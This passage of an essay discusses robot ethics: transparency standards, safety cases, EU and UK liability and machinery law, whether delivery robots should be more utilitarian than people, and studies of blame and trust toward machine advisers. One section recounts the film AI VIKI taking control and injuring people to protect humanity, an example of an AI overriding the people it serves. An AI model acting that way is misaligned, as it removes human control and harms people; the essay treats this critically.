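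The engineering association IEEE published a transparency standard, IEEE 7001, which Winfield helped develop. It defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 for none up to 5, for each of several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. A patient may need only a plain explanation of why the robot stopped, while an investigator may need a detailed record of its decisions. A hospital could require a particular level for each group when it buys a robot. The standard covers only whether people can find out what a robot did and why, so a robot with a bad cost function could still score well.

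A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The main claim might be that a robot is safe in one hospital's corridors, supported by smaller claims about sensing, braking and staff training, with test results for each. Any of the designs can have a safety case. For a constrained robot, it has to justify the limit and show that the robot stays within it. For a maximising robot, it has to justify the values the robot assigns to outcomes and the predictions it makes. For a learned policy, it has to rely heavily on tests.

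The safety case also records who accepted which risk, and on what evidence, before anyone got hurt. But the people who prepare it may assume the system is safe when they are supposed to show that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

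### What the law requires

Four recent laws deal with different parts of the problem.

| Law | When it applies | Fixed limits or weighing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Mainly a judgement of the safety people may expect, with fixed limits from other laws |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | From 20 January 2027 | Both |
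| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mainly weighing, with thresholds that the provider sets |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In stages, through further regulations | Both, using a minimum standard of safety |

The Product Liability Directive covers compensation and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a patient who developed an anxiety disorder after an encounter with the robot might have a claim even if it never touched her.

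Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning. It may consider both risks and benefits, but the directive doesn't tell it to subtract one from the other. Other laws set fixed limits, and if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. The manufacturer gets no similar presumption in its favour if the robot kept to the hospital's own half-metre rule.

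The directive also makes it risky for a manufacturer to sell a robot that nobody can explain. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses. If the technology is so complex that the patient would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, she may only need to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The directive therefore makes it easier to get compensation for harm caused by a learned policy, but it doesn't help decide who is to blame.

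The Machinery Regulation applies before anyone gets hurt. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, reduce them as far as possible through design, add protection against those that remain, and warn users about the rest. These steps involve weighing risks, but the regulation also sets a fixed limit for autonomous machines whose behaviour evolves. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. Engineers have to define that space, much as they would for a shield or a barrier function.

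These machines must also record data about the safety-related decisions their safety software makes, and the data must remain available for a year. Logs of the software's versions must remain available for five years. Both records are for authorities that check whether the machine complies, so a patient would normally need a court order to get them from the manufacturer.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Whether a delivery robot counts as high-risk depends on what its AI does and which product laws cover it. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds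 that they set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so a provider could choose a limit of 1 in 10,000, but would have to justify it as appropriate to the system's purpose. The system must also log events automatically, and people must be able to oversee it.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a road vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, which is in effect a chance constraint with no set probability. The government must also write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The first aim sets a minimum standard, and a utilitarian would welcome the second. Unlike Germany's rules on dilemmas, the Act itself doesn't specify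 how a car may choose between people.

The Act also makes accepting responsibility in advance a legal requirement. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or developer, that answers for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The entity commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need. The offence is more serious if this leads to a death or serious injury.

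Under a British law from 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act adds inspectors, who investigate incidents to make future ones less likely, not to establish blame or liability. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car may therefore get money from an insurer and an explanation from an inspector, but would have to rely on the courts or the police to find out whether anyone was to blame.

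## Should a robot be more utilitarian than a person?

Utilitarianism is a demanding theory for people to follow. Under it, a porter should miss his daughter's school play if working an extra shift would do more good, and his own sore back counts no more than anyone else's. Few people live like that, and many philosophers think nobody has to. A delivery robot has no family, doesn't get tired, and gains nothing from working less. If the usual reasons for demanding less of people don't apply to it, engineers could hold it to the stricter theory.

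The case for making a robot more utilitarian than a person is strongest when only the robot would be damaged. Under ordinary morality, a porter may refuse to throw himself down the stairs to break a patient's fall. Giving a robot the same permission would be strange, since the hospital would lose only a machine. People also miscalculate in their own favour, as Hooker warned, and probably do so more at the end of a night shift. Engineers can program a robot to give a stranger's good exactly the same weight as its owner's, and it can calculate a stopping distance faster than any porter.

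The Reducing Suffering essay defends consequentialist machines from the point of view of the people they might hurt. It argues that an agent's good intentions matter mainly to the agent, while potential victims care about what happens to them, as they would in a thunderstorm. The essay adds that a theory of duty may contain no rule about which ethics to install in a machine, so even an engineer who accepts such a theory could build a consequentialist robot.

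Both points go too far. People object to being used as well as to being hurt. A patient whom a robot deliberately used as a cushion for someone else would have a complaint that a patient hurt by accident would not. And if a theory of duty forbids killing the innocent, it would hardly allow an engineer to build a machine that kills them on her behalf.

### One thought too many

*There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2009) approaches the question through the film *I, Robot*. VIKI, a central computer, interprets Asimov's First Law as protecting humanity as a whole, so it takes control and restrains people, injuring some, to save the species from itself. The film gives no reason to think that VIKI's predictions are wrong, yet the audience is supposed to side with Del Spooner, the detective who fights it.

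Spooner already hated robots because one had saved him from drowning instead of a young girl. It had estimated his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%. Grau considers whether the robot got the value of the outcomes wrong, since the girl had a longer life ahead of her and probably more people to grieve for her. Her survival would have to be worth more than four times as much as his (45 divided by 11) for the robot to try to save her. Extra years alone probably wouldn't be enough, because if she had 75 years left and he had 45, her survival would be worth only 1.7 times as much. But Grau thinks Spooner's real objection is to the robot calculating at all.

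The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection to utilitarianism. A man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife because she is his wife and morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". Grau calls this the integrity objection. Utilitarianism requires people to set aside the attachments and projects that make them who they are. A utilitarian can tell the man to save his wife without calculating, but Grau points out that this doesn't answer Williams, because the theory would still justify the rescue by its benefit to everyone.

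Grau finds this objection powerful for people but doubts that it has much force for machines. The objection depends on what he calls an "existential" self, one that can ask whether its life has meaning. A robot without such a self has no projects for morality to override. Designers largely decide whether a robot has this kind of self, and Grau thinks they may have a duty to leave it out. It could be wrong to build a robot with a life of its own and then make it give that life up, especially if a simpler machine would do the job as well.

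This also answers Gips, who rejected Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves". Grau sees nothing wrong with making a machine serve people if it has no sentience, autonomy or existential self.

Part of the integrity objection still applies, though, because it concerns the person being helped. In Williams's example, the wife might hope that her husband acts simply because she is his wife. A patient might also want a nurse who comes because she cares about him. A robot without feelings can't offer this under any ethical theory, so this part of the objection isn't a reason to prefer a constrained robot.

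Promises are a more practical problem. People can still have claims on a robot that has no interests of its own. If the hospital has told a patient that a robot will stay by her bed, for example, she has a claim on the robot even though it has no attachment to her.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone may sensibly accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next month, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But the relief of patients upstairs who got their medicine sooner doesn't compensate a patient who breaks her hip in the corridor.

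This objection concerns the people an agent affects, so engineers can't remove it by changing the agent. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient for organs violates the patient's rights, and so would a surgical robot that did the same. Grau therefore concludes that robots should not act as utilitarians towards people.

The two objections apply to different parts of utilitarianism. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) use a distinction from moral psychology between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Impartial beneficence means helping whoever would benefit most, without favouring oneself or one's family. Instrumental harm means hurting some people to help others more. The integrity objection is mainly about impartial beneficence, and the separateness objection is mainly about instrumental harm.

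Grau's argument therefore supports a robot that is more utilitarian than a person about whom it helps and what it gives up, but not about whom it harms. The corridor robot would wreck itself to save a patient and would bring a homeless man's medicine as promptly as a surgeon's, but it wouldn't knock one patient over to stop two others from falling.

A utilitarian can reply that the theory does recognise separate people, because it counts each of them equally. She can add that if other people's gains could never justify anyone's loss, the hospital, which expects some falls, couldn't use the robot at all. Rawls's supporters need to distinguish between harming a chosen victim and having patients share a small risk in return for a service they all use. That distinction seems sound, and one way to program it is to limit each person's risk. But it also means that the separateness of persons rules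 out only some trade-offs between them.

### Robots among robots

Grau thinks utilitarianism may suit the way robots treat each other. Rawls's objection to utilitarianism assumes separate individuals, and robots may not be individuals in the relevant sense. The Roomba in Grau's example can clean a floor without help from other machines, but that kind of independence doesn't give it rights.

His proposal depends on what the robots are like. If they feel nothing, they can follow a general consequentialist theory and do whatever produces the best results overall. If they can feel but have no individual identity, both people and other robots should treat them in a utilitarian way. If a robot has an individual identity like a person's, as the robot Sonny does in the film, nobody should sacrifice it for the greater good.

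Robert Nozick discussed the view that people may sacrifice an animal, but not a person, to prevent a greater loss. Grau uses this view as his model for robots that have feelings but no individual identity. Nozick doubted that the view was the whole truth even about animals, and Frances Kamm objected that it would be wrong to make one animal suffer greatly to spare many others a slight pain. Grau is inclined to agree with her, but still thinks that sacrificing one animal for many is much less offensive than sacrificing one person.

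Suppose three of the hospital's delivery robots are about to roll down a staircase, and a fourth can stop them by driving into their path and wrecking itself. If all four are empty, it should. But if the fourth robot carries the only dose of a drug, or belongs to a visitor, the sacrifice also affects a person. Robots could be purely utilitarian toward each other only in the rare cases where nobody depends on them.

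### Why a utilitarian might build a rule-follower

A utilitarian who rejects all these objections might still build a robot that follows rules, because, as Hooker argued, calculating is often a poor way to do good. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished an intuitive level, at which people follow simple principles they have learned, from a critical level, at which they work out what would be best and choose which principles to follow. He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need the intuitive level.

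Like Hare's archangel, an imagined being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, a robot doesn't panic or invent excuses for itself. But it lacks the archangel's knowledge, and may fail to detect a child behind a linen trolley. On Hare's view, it should therefore do some of its own calculating when its information is good and follow fixed principles otherwise.

A robot could use the two levels more easily than a person can. Someone who knows that the rule against lying is only a useful device may be tempted to make an exception when a lie is convenient. With a robot, the engineers can do the critical thinking and install only the rules. Williams called a similar arrangement among people "Government House utilitarianism", in which an elite reasons about consequences while everybody else follows rules without knowing why. Although the robot can't resent this arrangement, patients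 could, so the hospital should publish the rules and the reasons for them.

Rule utilitarianism goes further and makes the rules the standard of rightness. The essay on Reducing Suffering objects that if the best rules are those with the best consequences, the only rule anybody needs is to do whatever has the best consequences. A machine that follows any other rules will sometimes do less good than it could. A rule utilitarian can repeat Hooker's points about mistakes and trust, but according to the essay, an act utilitarian would adopt simpler rules anyway.

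The best rules for robots might be much more complicated than the best rules for people. A code for people has to be short enough to teach to each generation, but engineers can easily copy a rule with a thousand exceptions into a robot. With enough exceptions, following the code would lead to nearly the same actions as following act utilitarianism. But patients still have to anticipate what the robot will do, so the rules that affect them directly should stay simple.

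### One program in a thousand hospitals

A porter who makes a bad exception to a rule usually does so once, in one place, but a robot's program may run in thousands of machines. Suppose a thousand hospitals each face the same rare emergency. If each has a porter with an independent 2% chance of misjudging it, about 20 porters will misjudge it. If each instead has a robot running the same program, and there is a 2% chance that the program has a flaw that makes it misjudge the emergency, probably none of the robots will make the mistake, but there is a 2% chance that all thousand will.

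The expected number of mistakes is 20 in both cases. Copying makes things worse only if a thousand simultaneous failures do more than a thousand times the harm of one, as they might if the hospitals rely on each other for spare beds. If the emergencies happen months apart, copying may be an advantage, because engineers can find the flaw after the first accident and correct every machine, which they can't do with a thousand porters.

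Copying a robot's program also turns a single choice into a policy. A surgeon might secretly kill one patient and use that patient's organs to save five others without anyone else changing their behaviour. A program that did this in a thousand hospitals could hardly stay secret, and people would start avoiding hospitals. A utilitarian designer has to count that harm, so she has a much stronger reason to install a firm ban on such killings than the surgeon has to follow one. Anyone who finds a lie that persuades one robot to hurt a patient for the greater good could also use it on every copy.

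Networking robots together can weaken the case for rules. A thousand robots that each pass 200 patients a day would make 73 million passes a year. If they pooled their records, engineers could estimate the risk of a fall far better than any porter could.

A network can also let robots make exceptions to a rule safely. Suppose a shortcut runs through intensive care, where one delivery an hour disturbs nobody but fifty would keep patients awake. A hospital may have to ban all its human porters from using the shortcut because none of them knows how many others are about to use it, but networked robots can take turns so that only one goes through each hour.

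A utilitarian has less reason to give copied, networked robots fixed rules about frequent, minor matters, because mistakes there show up quickly in the data. She has more reason to give them fixed rules about rare, serious harms, because engineers may discover a mistake only after many machines have made it.

### Blame at the switch

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested whether people apply different moral standards to robots and people. In two online experiments with 316 participants in all, participants more strongly expected a robot than a person to sacrifice one life to save several, and they blamed the robot more for not doing so. They generally thought a person was permitted to make the sacrifice, but still blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

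Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, repeated the comparison three times with pictures. Four miners are in a runaway train. A repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can save them by directing the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. In the third experiment, the agent instead drops a heavy cart onto the track. The table gives average blame on a sliding scale.

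| Experiment | Agent | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for letting four die |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (633 people) | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| | Mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third (423 people), text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| | Mechanical-looking robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

Participants blamed the robot much less than the human for the sacrifice, which was the clearest difference, and only slightly more for letting the four die. The second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce this pattern. Its participants blamed both agents more for acting than for doing nothing, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the robot.

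The pattern also depended on details that shouldn't matter morally. In the first experiment, it disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. It also didn't appear for a robot that looked human, although the text was identical. But the evidence about appearance is weak. In the third experiment, chance would produce such a large difference in the pattern about 8% of the time even if people judged the human and the mechanical robot alike.

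Between 23% and 36% of participants in each experiment said that a machine was not a proper target for blame, and some of them showed this by setting the blame scale to zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a participant approves of what the robot did or that they think the question makes no sense. In the two experiments that found the pattern, it remained after these participants were excluded.

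Other research is divided. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the type of agent nor its choice affected judgements of wrongness. According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, several studies suggest that people want drivers and driverless cars to make similar choices in unavoidable accidents.

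In one study of a military dilemma, over 80% of the participants who were willing to judge machines thought the agent should launch a missile strike, whether it was a human drone pilot or an artificial agent. But they blamed the human and the machine differently. *AI in the Sky*, which reports the study, suggests that this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its decision. If so, people may blame a machine differently from a person without wanting it to act differently.

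People may also want robots to consider more than the number of lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on rescues after an accident, in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, even though saving the two would have left more survivors.

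### Cars that people praise but won't buy

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys about driverless cars. In one of them, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Across the surveys, people approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers. They also opposed laws requiring the sacrifice and said such laws would make them less likely to buy a driverless car.

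A utilitarian designer could use this result to argue against a utilitarian car, because a safer design can save fewer lives if fewer people buy it. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in a region, and deaths fall in proportion to the number of people who switch to driverless cars. If cars that protect their passengers are 80% safer and 60% of drivers buy them, 520 people die. If self-sacrificing cars are 81% safer but only 20% of drivers buy them, 838 people die. These figures are invented, and real buyers might care more about price than about rare dilemmas.

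The Moral Machine experiment found that people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Its participants had chosen to visit the experiment's website, so they weren't a representative sample of any country. The dilemmas also presented every outcome as certain, but no car can predict outcomes with certainty. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the experiment had forced people to choose between kinds of victim. When Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat the victims equally, most did. That result agrees better with Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics than with the Moral Machine's preference for the young.

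Even in the forced choices, people consider responsibility as well as the value of lives. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) describes follow-up experiments that varied where the car was heading and whether there was a crossing signal. When there was no signal and the car was already heading for the person generally spared less often, participants judged the case much as if that person were crossing illegally. To learn from such answers how much people value different lives, a car must also model how they assign responsibility.

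### Utilitarian advisers

People look less favourably on a machine that recommends a sacrifice than on a person who does. In four British studies with 2,604 participants in all, Myers and Everett described human and artificial advisers who recommended utilitarian or non-utilitarian choices. In the first study, 1,008 people considered cases such as smothering a crying baby to hide five others from soldiers, or redirecting poisonous gas from a room of several people to a room with one. They trusted the artificial advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice.

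Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was the means of saving the others, as with the baby, but more when it was a side effect, as with the gas. The greater trust in the side-effect cases was largely due to agreement, since 70% of participants' own answers to those cases were utilitarian, compared with 42% when the death was a means. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, people trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of case.

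The second study, with 1,030 people, added choices about whom to help. In one, an engineer must decide whether to spend a week building houses for charity or with her lonely, housebound mother. Only 22% of the answers to these questions were utilitarian. People again trusted the utilitarian advisers less, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for agreement. Distrust remained when the advice was to harm someone, though it was stronger towards human advisers than artificial ones. Participants were also more surprised when an artificial adviser gave non-utilitarian advice.

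A later study asked 377 people to guess which of four advisers was a machine. The most common choice, at 48.5%, was the adviser who always recommended killing one colleague to save the others. Participants most trusted the adviser who never recommended this. They even preferred that adviser to one whose recommendation changed when the number of lives at stake rose from 5 to 1,000, although they agreed with the two about equally.

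These results support Grau's view that a utilitarian machine would be a poor adviser on how to treat other people, at least if people have to trust it. They don't show how people would react to a robot that acts for itself and, unlike the engineer, has no mother to look after. Myers and Everett also cite a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which people trusted both humans and self-driving cars more when they chose to sacrifice one person to save several.

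People outside Britain share this distrust too. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than artificial ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their own judgements towards the machine's advice, especially when it was based on duty. Wolff's dissertation, which reports four studies, similarly found no meaningful difference between how much artificial and human advisers changed people's minds. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who say they distrust a machine will ignore its advice.

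People may be more comfortable with a machine that applies moral standards than with one that makes moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for decision-making, though individual answers varied widely. When participants explained their answers, 35% of those asked about compliance mentioned that AI lacks ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about decisions. So a robot's lack of self-interest, which seemed to be a reason to make it utilitarian, may make people more willing to let it enforce rules.

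### What opinion can settle

Surveys can help designers predict whether people will buy a car, avoid a hospital or follow a robot's advice. A utilitarian has to include these reactions in her calculation. If she measures well-being by preferences, what people want from robots also counts directly. The Reducing Suffering essay accepts that a robot designed on this basis might have to act as if it followed a theory of duty, because people preferred that.

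Surveys can't show that the preferences are right. People expect machines to be utilitarian, but that expectation may come from films. Malle and Scheutz's participants changed their judgements when a drawing made the robot look more human, yet no plausible moral theory makes the permissibility of killing a miner depend on the robot's appearance. The same person may also approve of a self-sacrificing car as a citizen but refuse to buy it as a passenger. A survey can reveal that conflict, but someone still has to decide which preference should guide the design.

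A deontologist may care most about whether the people at risk consent. The hospital could ask its patients whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of a fall in return for faster medicine. Even if 90% said yes, they couldn't consent for the patients who said no, who would still have to walk down the corridor.
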